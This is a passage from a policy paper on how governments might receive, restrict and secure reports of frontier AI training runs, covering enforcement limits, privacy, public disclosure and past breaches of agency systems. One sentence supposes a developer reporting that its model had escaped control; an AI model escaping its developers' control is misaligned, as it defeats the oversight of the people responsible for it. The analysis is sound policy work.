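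**Enforcement.** Suppose Example AI has promised in its published safety framework to reach RAND level 3 before any large run. In its report of 20 April, it discloses that the cluster will be at level 2 until 1 July. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The company could be fined up to $61 million for the 61 days from 1 May to 30 June, with its own honest report as the evidence. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep the report vague.

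US cyber-incident law is a partial model for limiting who may see or use a report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious attacks to CISA. Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely through such a report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. The main exception is for a regulator that accepts the CISA report in place of one it would otherwise require. Officials may still use the information to respond to threats and to prosecute crimes connected with the attack. The reports are exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws, and private plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence.

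The word "solely" prevents a company from protecting itself by confessing first. If an auditor or an employee independently showed that Example AI's cluster was at level 2, the government could use that evidence. The law also gives companies a reason to report, because if one stays silent and CISA has to subpoena it, the agency can pass the answers to the Attorney General or a regulator for enforcement.

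But a company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, while an AI developer may have caused the danger it reports. If a company reported that its model had escaped control, a complete ban on regulatory use of reports would be hard to defend if it prevented the government from ordering the company to stop. A training-run law should therefore let officials use a report to prevent future harm, but not to punish past conduct that they know about only from the report. False reports and failures to file should remain punishable.

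**Export restrictions** are harder to classify because officials present them as preventive, as they did with the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models. The national security exception in the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover such an order. A narrower exception could require the agency's head to find in writing that the danger is imminent and that no lesser step would work. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure adds a useful safeguard, a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

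On its *Industrial Base Surveys* page, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises that individual answers to its survey won't affect a company's eligibility or consideration for government funding. It also describes any forecasts as speculative and for aggregate, statistical purposes. The promise covers only that survey, is not part of the regulation printed below it, and doesn't mention enforcement or export controls.

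BIS took the opposite view in its 2024 proposal for AI reports, saying in the Federal Register that answers about cybersecurity would help the government determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. A company that reported level 2 security might then lose defence business to a rival that had described the same weakness more vaguely. But it would also be odd for the government to buy a model that its own files showed to be easy to steal. Purchasing officials can avoid both problems by asking every bidder about security in the tender and checking the answers under the contract, so they would not need to open the training-run reports.

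These restrictions would be hard to enforce within one bureau, because an export official who has read a report will remember what it said. In any later case against the company, the law could require the government to show where its evidence came from.

### People named in a report

A training-run report can contain personal information about company staff, informants, cloud customers and users.

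Responses to BIS surveys normally name a contact and an official who certifies the answers. FOIA exemption 6 protects files about individuals where disclosure would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, and would usually cover their contact details. The FRONTIER Act protects privacy inconsistently. The public version of a verification organisation's assessment may omit personal information. But the yearly compliance audit must list the people involved, and the bill allows redactions for privacy only if another law requires them. Example AI might therefore have to publish the names of security staff who helped the auditor.

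Informants need more protection than the removal of their names. If only six engineers knew that Example AI's cluster was at level 2, a detailed tip would narrow the search to those six. In California, the Attorney General's yearly summary of employee reports must not compromise an employee's confidentiality. But when the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services passes on a full employee report, they must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and the law does not mention the employee. At federal level, FOIA exemption 7 can protect a confidential source in records compiled for law enforcement. Because CAISI is a testing centre, it might have trouble showing that its records qualify, and would then have to depend more on exemption 6.

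Cloud customers may never learn that a report mentions them. If a provider reports that a customer used 900,000 chip-days, BIS notifies the provider, which submitted the information, before releasing it, and the provider may not object strongly. BIS should notify the customer too. Under BIS's survey rules, a company cannot refuse to answer because of a private non-disclosure agreement, and giving a total when BIS asked for specific figures counts as non-compliance. A provider therefore cannot protect its customers by reporting only their combined use. To protect them, BIS would have to limit its questions, for instance by asking for the names only of customers that used more than 100,000 chip-days.

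User conversations are the most sensitive material and the easiest to leave out. A company that tests whether people can defeat its safeguards may use real conversations in which somebody describes an illness or a crime. If it attaches the raw results to its report, the government receives those conversations without a request or a warrant. The Stored Communications Act limits when providers of certain communication services may hand over the contents of messages, but courts have not settled how far it covers conversations with an AI model. A reporting law should forbid companies from attaching user conversations to routine reports. If an example is necessary, staff can write an artificial one that shows the same weakness.

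#### The Privacy Act and impact assessments

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies when a federal agency keeps records about individuals in a system from which it retrieves them by name or another personal identifier. It therefore covers a database of informants searchable by name, but usually not a file that staff look up under "Example AI", even if that file names ten employees. For records the Act covers, the agency must publish a notice describing the system, restrict disclosure without the person's written consent, and normally let people see and correct their records. It can claim exemptions for some investigative files, including those that would reveal a source who was promised confidentiality. The Act protects US citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many AI researchers. A later law gives citizens of some allied countries limited rights.

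The E-Government Act of 2002 separately requires privacy impact assessments. Before an agency develops or buys a computer system to handle personal information, it must assess how it will collect, use, share and secure that information. The duty also applies to a new electronic collection that puts the same questions to ten or more people or organisations outside the federal government and includes contact details. BIS expected between zero and fifteen companies to report, so the number might or might not reach ten. A new database containing names would require an assessment however many companies reported.

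European rules apply whether or not officials search by name. The Commission and other EU institutions are bound by Regulation 2018/1725 rather than the better-known General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies. The Commission needs a lawful basis for handling personal data, such as carrying out a public task. It may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose and must not keep the data in identifiable form longer than necessary. People can generally ask to see and correct what it holds about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees compliance. If the Commission wanted to send the US government a file naming Example AI's engineers, it would also have to meet the rules on transfers outside the EU, so removing the names would be simpler.

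### What the public loses

This secrecy makes it hard for people outside government to judge the companies or the officials who oversee them. Example AI could report level 2 security in April and tell its customers in May that its protections were excellent. If thieves copied the weights in June, the public might never learn that the agency had known of the weakness and done nothing. An official who favoured one company could ignore its late notices while pursuing a rival's, and outsiders could not compare the two.

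Axios reported that companies were able to send back changes to a draft of the White House's unpublished framework, which gives the objection some force. California's legislators found that transparency advances accountability and public trust, yet they exempted the most informative documents in the same statute. They had a reason, since publishing how a cluster is protected would help thieves, but that reason doesn't apply to every entry in a report, and it doesn't apply forever.

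**Publishing totals** would partly answer the objection. BIS already does something similar for companies that report offsets, the side deals attached to foreign arms sales. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality* section bars it from publicly disclosing a firm's information without written permission but lets it use combined data in a report to Congress. A newer law, *Exemption from disclosure* in the U.S. Code, lets a Secretary publish anonymised data when disclosure is in the national security interest.

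A published total can still reveal a company's plans when few companies have filed. Suppose three companies report runs totalling 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Example AI, one of the three, can subtract its own 3.1 × 10^26 and learn that the other two plan 8.9 × 10^26 between them. With only two companies, each can work out the other's exact figure. The agency could delay the totals by a year and publish ranges when fewer than five companies have filed.

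Figures about the agency's own work reveal much less. It could publish the number of notices it received, how many arrived late, how long staff took to reply and how often they offered security help. It could also report how often the Under Secretary overrode the DPA's secrecy rule or used a report in an enforcement case. These figures would show if the agency was failing to reply to notices, but would not identify a careless company.

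**Reports to legislators** can contain more detail. The FRONTIER Act would allow a classified annex to the emergency orders that Congress receives, and would require the Secretary to report on those orders to four committees twice a year. The Act's yearly summary of incidents would contain only anonymised and combined information. For training-run reports, members of both parties could inspect a sample of full files on the agency's premises. FOIA does not authorise an agency to withhold information from Congress, but section 705(d) lacks the express exception for Congress that the deleted 1953 paragraph contained. A new law should include such an exception.

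The public would still have to trust the members of Congress who had read the reports, without being able to read them itself. Companies would also worry about leaks, because members can reveal secrets in a floor speech without being prosecuted. But inspection by rival parties would make it harder for an administration to hide favouritism, and a member who found a problem could demand a hearing without quoting the file.

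**Delayed release** is the most direct reply, because some entries, such as the planned compute and dates, lose most of their sensitivity once the model is on sale. The U.S. Code's *Protection of proprietary rights* section provides a precedent in another field by limiting protection for certain research results to five years. A reporting law could make the compute, dates and expected capabilities public one year after the model's release, or three years after the report was filed if the company never released the model. Entries on security would stay secret while the company used the protections they describe, and informants' identities would stay secret permanently.

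The agency could extend the delay for a particular entry by giving a written reason. Someone outside the company should be able to challenge the extension, as state attorneys general could challenge excessive redactions in assessments under the FRONTIER Act. Automatic release would require a new statute, because BIS could not adopt such a timetable under the DPA. Section 705(d) sets no end date for secrecy once a company has asked for confidential treatment. To release the information, BIS would need the company's consent or a finding that continued secrecy was contrary to the national defence.

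## Cybersecurity of the reporting channel

Under the DPA, an official who leaks Example AI's report can go to prison, but that threat does little to deter a foreign spy who copies it from abroad. If BIS had finished its 2024 rule, one bureau would have held the training plans of up to fifteen companies and descriptions of how each protected its model weights. A spy could then have stolen all of this by breaching that bureau, instead of having to breach each company.

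BIS recognized the problem and asked the public in the Federal Register how to collect and store the reports, yet its draft rule had companies send their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address. BIS would have told each company how to send its fuller answers only after receiving its notice. The bureau took more care with confidential comments on the rule itself. Commenters had to mark each sensitive page, and BIS encouraged them to scan a paper copy of the public version so that nobody could recover the redacted text.

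Several proposals from the consultation would have changed how much information BIS had to protect. Chaudhry proposed collecting a chip-by-chip registry and raw test data, which would have added a great deal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed annual reporting, which would have cut the number of notices from sixty a year to fifteen but sacrificed early warning. IAPS proposed tags that would have let another agency read selected reports for a limited time, which is safer than emailing copies that the agency can keep.

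### Who would want the reports

A foreign intelligence service would gain the most from the specimen report. It would learn that the weights are at one site in Ohio and that the site stays at RAND level 2 until 1 July. By the end of 30 June, 61 days into the 90-day run, a saved copy of the weights would already have taken about 2.1 × 10^26 operations to train, ten times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. If the service had every company's report, it could also target the least secure site first.

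A competitor would care more about the compute, the dates and the planned training on software tasks, which would help it decide when to release its own model. A reputable company is unlikely to hire hackers to get this information, but it might well hire an official who has read the file. Traders could use the same entries, especially any later corrections to them. Example AI's cluster costs $4.8 million a day at the rental price assumed earlier, so news that the company had abandoned or doubled a run could move the shares of a listed developer or its chip supplier. Criminals with no interest in AI could threaten to publish whatever they had stolen.

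Insiders such as officials, contractors and the administrators of the agency's computers already have access to reports, so they can copy one without defeating any security. They might do so for money or because they think the public should know.

An intruder could also use the channel to request information that a company had not reported. Under BIS's proposal, companies would have expected follow-up questions from the bureau by email. Someone who controlled the bureau's mailbox could have asked Example AI about its guards and door locks, and the company's lawyers would have tried to answer fully. Keeping the reporting form short would not prevent this, because the intruder writes the questions.

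### What has happened to similar government files

CISA held the federal records most like the entry on protections in a training-run report. Under an anti-terrorism programme, chemical plants used its Chemical Security Assessment Tool to report which dangerous substances they held, where their security was weak, and what fences, locks and alarms they had. In January 2024 intruders got into a remote-access device connected to the tool. CISA (2024) told the plants that it had noticed the intrusion on 26 January, three days after it began, and had taken the system offline at once. It found no sign that anyone had copied data or got past the device, but it could not rule out that the intruders had seen the plants' files.

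The press knew about the break-in before most of the chemical plants did. The Record reported it in March, as its later article *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes. The letters to the plants are dated 20 June, 146 days after CISA noticed the intruders, and TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* calls them the first official disclosure. CISA advises other organizations on network security, so a new office for AI reports should not expect to do better without effort.

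BIS plans to use email, and hackers have already breached the email of another agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The OCC (2025) learned on 11 February 2025 of unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes. Hackers had accessed more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails between May 2024 and February 2025, according to WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress*. The Paypers' *Hackers infiltrated 100 US bank regulators' emails for more than a year*, citing Bloomberg, gives a longer period and credits a Microsoft security team with spotting the activity. Even in the shorter period, intruders with the same access to BIS's mailbox could have read the July, October and January notices.

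In mid-April the OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives that it was still working out how much highly sensitive information about their finances the intruders had seen. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon cut back what they sent the OCC electronically. If that is right, a breach can deprive an agency of future reports as well as expose past ones, even when the agency has long supervised the companies and has strong powers over them.

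Traders have profited from a breach of a government reporting system before. Listed companies can send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a test filing to check that its EDGAR system will accept the final one, and some put their real unpublished earnings in the test. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker extracted such files in 2016 and that traders used them to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million.

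The SEC's technical staff found and repaired the flaw in 2016, but Jay Clayton, who became chairman in May 2017, did not hear about the intrusion until that August. Clayton (2017), in *Testimony on “Examining the SEC’s Agenda, Operations, and Budget”*, told a House committee that he had disclosed it in September, once he knew that it might have led to illegal trading. He also corrected an earlier statement that the intrusion had exposed no personal information, because investigators had since found two people's Social Security numbers in a test filing. At *Senate Hearing 115-134*, a senator complained that the SEC had not told all of its own commissioners about the intrusion.

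Clayton responded by hiring security staff and consultants, reviewing what data EDGAR collected, and revising the rules on when staff must alert senior officials. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* made 14 further recommendations.

In December 2024 an attacker breached the US Treasury through a supplier. The Treasury Department (2024) told Congress that the attacker, working for the Chinese state, had stolen a key from a company that provided remote technical support and used it to reach staff computers and the unclassified documents on them. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reported in *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's* that the hackers opened more than 3,000 files but could not get into the classified or email systems. Lyngaas reported in *Chinese hackers breached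 US government office that assesses foreign investments* that they also reached the office that can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Like a recipient of training-run reports, that office learns about companies' plans before the public does.

Intrusions have continued since. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity in a system holding records from court-authorised surveillance. Thomas (2026) reports in *FBI Warns Congress* that the intruders came in through an outside vendor. A Pentagon personnel database was open to unauthorised users from October 2025 until July 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Keystone Kash and Pentagon Pete Hit by Twin Humiliations*. Those users obtained unencrypted personal data on about three million people, living and dead.

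In November the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and at least one other intelligence agency discovered a breach of an unclassified system. Officials believe the hackers used an AI hacking tool that anyone could download, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). A recipient agency should therefore also plan for attackers with fewer resources than the best-funded foreign intelligence services.

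| Government holding | Intruders' access before detection | Delay between detection and notice |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's chemical-security tool, 2024 | 3 days | 146 days, to the plants |
| SEC's EDGAR system, 2016 | About five months, judging by the trades | At least eight months, to the public |
| Treasury staff computers, 2024 | Not stated in its letter | 22 days, to Congress |
| OCC email, 2024–25 | Nine months or more | 56 days to Congress, 62 to bank chief executives |
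| FBI surveillance records, 2026 | Not made public | 15 days, to Congress |

If the agency discovered a breach on 1 May and took as long as CISA did to give notice, Example AI would hear about it eight weeks after its 90-day run had ended.

### Holding less, in separate places

The design of the reporting form matters more than any technical defence, because an intruder can't copy data the agency never received. The SEC eventually applied this principle to EDGAR, which no longer includes filers' Social Security numbers or dates of birth, according to Financial Planning's *SEC outlines cybersecurity changes after probe of EDGAR hack*. The stolen earnings figures were an even clearer case of needless collection, since the SEC had no use for real numbers in test filings. An agency that takes training-run reports should give companies a dummy report for testing and make its website reject attachments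 it didn't request.

Collecting too little information can make it harder for an agency to warn people after a breach. CISA had not collected the addresses of the plant workers it checked against a terrorist watchlist, so after the break-in it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning. An AI agency needs at least one current contact for every company it might have to warn, and the duty desk in the specimen report would be enough.

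The most dangerous documents can stay with the developer. Officials who want to see the cluster's floor plans, network diagrams or raw red-team results can read them on the developer's own computers and take away a sentence or two of conclusions. The developer already has these documents, so this creates no new copies.

Officials must travel to read the documents, and the company might alter one before they arrive. The company can make any change detectable by running each document through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and sending the code to the agency. The code doesn't reveal the document's contents, but changing even a comma produces a different code. If the agency receives the code on 20 April, an inspector who reads the document in June can tell whether anyone has altered it since.

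The remaining entries should be in separate databases, so that one intrusion doesn't expose everything. Replacing the company's name with a reference number gives limited protection, because few companies could run 100,000 chips for 90 days and a reader who follows the industry could probably guess which one it was. The databases also need different administrators, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can reach every database it controls. The OCC's intruders used one administrator's account to reach more than a hundred mailboxes.

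Sharing reports widely raises the risk of theft. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient should have, but their scheme would also send descriptions of each developer's security standards to other participating developers and to independent experts. If fifteen such bodies each hold a copy, and each has the 2 per cent yearly chance of theft assumed earlier, the chance of at least one theft is about 26 per cent a year. Other developers can learn from a good defence without knowing which company uses it, so the agency could remove company names or publish general advice instead.

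### Keys, accounts and logs

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the right key. CISA explains in its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* that it had encrypted all the plants' data and kept the keys hidden from the kind of access the intruders had. This protection, which the Pentagon's personnel records lacked, is probably the main reason the break-in at such a sensitive database appears to have done little harm.

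Encryption does not protect a file once an intruder controls the computer of someone allowed to read it, as happened in the Treasury breach. Officials should therefore read the most sensitive entries on computers they use for nothing else, with no email or web browser.

Those entries could also require two officials' keys, so that no single employee can open them. A stricter version would give the second key to the developer, so that nobody at the agency could read the entries without the company's knowledge. But a company with something to hide could then lock officials out when they most needed access. Leaving the second key with the agency's inspector general would be safer, and the inspector general could also see how often staff asked for it.

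Everyone who logs in, at the agency or at a company, should use a physical security key as well as a password. The Treasury's intruders stole employees' usernames and passwords, which are much less useful without the key. Accounts used by software can't be protected this way, because software can't press the button on a key. The OCC's attackers used one of these accounts, which had an administrator's powers. A software account should be able to do only its one task. If it backs up encrypted files, for example, it should have no means of reading them.

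Suppliers need similar limits, because intruders entered the Treasury and the FBI through suppliers. A support technician should have access only when an official opens a session, and the session should end when the repair is finished. The agency should put its questions to companies on the reporting website and never in an email, to guard against questions forged in its name. A company that doubts a question is genuine can call the agency on a number it already has.

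Logs of who opened which report are easier to use here than in most government systems because the channel has few users and few reports. If five officials each opened all sixty reports twice a year, that would be 600 openings, or about a dozen a week, few enough for a supervisor to ask about each one. The agency could also plant a decoy report from an invented company, which nobody would have a reason to read, and set an alarm for any attempt to open it. The log has to be stored where the system's administrators can't edit it. The Treasury credited detailed logs with helping it respond to the 2024 intrusion.

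### Staff, deletion and breach notices

The agency should vet the staff who read the reports for debts, foreign pressure and ties to the companies, and forbid them to trade in the shares of developers or their suppliers. Vetting produces sensitive files. The Daily Beast reported that hackers claimed to have taken two to three terabytes of data from the FBI in 2026, including medical and psychiatric evaluations of staff and applicants. Such files would help a spy find someone to blackmail, so the agency should store them separately from the reports.

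Deleting reports on a schedule limits how much a single theft can expose. The files at risk in CISA's chemical tool dated from June 2007 to July 2023, when the programme's legal authority lapsed. Six months later, CISA still held the security plans, although it could no longer enforce the programme. Officials have little use for a description of Example AI's level 2 protections once the site has reached level 3, so the agency could delete it 90 days after that. The agency should ask the National Archives to approve this schedule before the first report arrives. If the law requires the company to keep its own copy for five years, investigators and members of Congress can still see what it told the government.

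Some breaches will happen anyway, and the developer then has to hear quickly, because only it can move the weights, change access credentials or delay the run. Federal law instead gives priority to Congress, which an agency must notify under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) within seven days of deciding that it has suffered a "major incident", broadly one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or the public. Because the seven days run from that decision, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) could take 56 days after discovering its breach to notify Congress.

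A training-run law should require the agency to telephone every affected duty desk within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion, even if it doesn't yet know what the intruders took. Some calls will be false alarms. But New York and Illinois will give developers only 72 hours to report their own incidents, so companies could fairly object to giving the government two months.

### Federal baselines and classified systems

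FISMA also requires agencies to protect information in proportion to the harm its loss could do. Under standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency rates a system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each rating is low if a failure would have a limited effect, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system's overall level is the highest of the three ratings.

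The agency then consults NIST's catalogue of safeguards, Special Publication 800-53, which has a baseline set for each level, with 287 safeguards for a moderate system and 370 for a high one. Agencies can add others, such as requiring two people to approve an action.

A list of companies that have filed would probably rate as moderate. The entries on protections and on who holds the weights should rate as high, since a thief who used them to steal a model capable of attacking power stations could cause a catastrophe. DPA reports would count as controlled unclassified information, meaning unclassified material that a law protects. The general rules for such information require only moderate protection of confidentiality, so the agency would have to choose the high level deliberately. A contractor that stores such information on its own computers normally has to follow a shorter NIST list of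 security requirements, Special Publication 800-171.

Meeting a security baseline doesn't prove that a system is safe. Intruders got into systems at CISA, the SEC, the Treasury, the OCC and the FBI when all five had to comply with FISMA.

Classified systems have fared better in the recent cases. They are generally not connected to the internet, and neither the Treasury intruders nor those who attacked the intelligence agencies in November are known to have reached one. A single company's notice may not meet the legal test for classification, which is whether disclosure could be expected to damage national security. A collection of notices is more likely to meet it, because the executive order on classification lets the government classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the test. A list of every large cluster ranked by the weakness of its defences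 would surely qualify.

Classifying a report slows work on it and limits who can read it. A security clearance often takes months, and people who are not US citizens generally can't get one, which rules out many AI researchers. Officials can read a classified file only in approved rooms. If the agency classified Example AI's report on 20 April, finding a cleared specialist might take much of the eleven days before training, and that specialist couldn't discuss the file with the company's uncleared engineers. The agency can avoid most of these problems by classifying only the compiled list and any intelligence about attackers, and by preparing an unclassified sentence that the duty desk can act on, such as a warning to replace a particular device.

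Other governments set less specific technical standards. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures for the information they obtain. A separate regulation, in force since January 2024, requires EU institutions to warn their shared cybersecurity service within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism for receiving incident reports and a confidential one for internal-use summaries. The office must protect the summaries from unauthorised access, but the statute doesn't specify how.

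### Storing the specimen report

Applied to the report of 20 April, these safeguards suggest four stores.

| Store | Entries | System | Readers | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Developer, duty desk, filing date, reference number | Moderate | All programme staff | None while the company keeps filing |
| Technical file | Compute, dates, architecture, data, training methods, expected capabilities, AI's share of the work | High | About a dozen | After any delayed public release |
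| Security file | Cluster, protections, holders of the weights, red-team summaries, anything else that bears on risk | High, on a separate network; the compiled list is classified | About six, two at a time | 90 days after the details are out of date |
| Developer's premises | Floor plans, network diagrams, raw test results | The company's own | Inspectors, by appointment | Company keeps them for five years |

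Example AI would fill in one form on a website, and software would divide the entries among the stores. The website should keep none of the data, because it is the part most exposed to attack. A device that passes data in only one direction can carry the security entries to their separate network, so that an intruder who takes over the website can't retrieve earlier reports. Separating the website from the stores also lets companies keep filing reports during a crisis. In late 2026 the Treasury took some systems offline at its financial-crimes bureau after a break-in, but banks could still file reports electronically, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

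Somebody who broke into the technical file would learn that a company planned a run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations from 1 May, and could perhaps guess which company, but would not learn where the cluster was or how well it was defended. The two files have to overlap, because officials who offer security help need the starting date as well as the site. Since two people must open the security file, two must also be on call every weekend, which a small office may find hard to staff.

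### Does the channel add more risk than it removes?

An opponent of reporting could accept all these safeguards and still argue that the government shouldn't hold a copy of the information. Companies' secrets are already at risk on their own computers, and a reporting law adds a second place to steal them from, run by a government with a poor security record. Supporters can answer that much of the report is hard to hide anyway, since a site that draws 140 megawatts is visible from the road. They can add that foreign intelligence services attack developers directly whether or not the government keeps a file on them.

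Whether the channel is worth its risk depends mainly on what the agency does with the reports. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a run that nobody has reported. Let h be the share of that risk that official help removes, and q the chance that thieves read the report in time to use it. If reading it makes a theft m times as likely, then

risk = 10% × (1 − h) × (1 + q × (m − 1))

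The table uses invented values for h and q and assumes that reading the report doubles the chance of theft (m = 2).

| What the agency does | Thieves read the report in 2% of cases | In 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| Gives help that removes a tenth of the risk | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Gives help that removes three-tenths | 7.1% | 8.4% |

If the agency provides no help, any chance of a leak raises the risk of theft. If its help removes a tenth of the risk, the channel reduces thefts as long as q, the chance of a leak, is below about 11 per cent. If the report included floor plans and guard schedules whose leak would make a theft four times as likely, q would have to be below 4 per cent. The length of time intruders stayed in the OCC's email suggests that 4 per cent is optimistic for a government mailbox, though perhaps not for a small store that requires two keys and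 is opened a dozen times a week.

A government should worry more about a leak than the table's averages suggest, because one breach of the agency would expose every developer at once, and CISA's specialists could not help fifteen companies move their weights in the same week. But the table counts only theft, so it leaves out the benefits of the channel, which can warn officials about a dangerous model and provide evidence that later improves the law.

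These considerations favour a notice that gives a contact, the compute and the dates, which would be of little use to a thief even if it leaked. The entry on protections is harder to justify, because it would do the most harm if it leaked and is useful only if somebody responds to it with help. An agency should leave that entry off its form until it has hired people who can provide such help.
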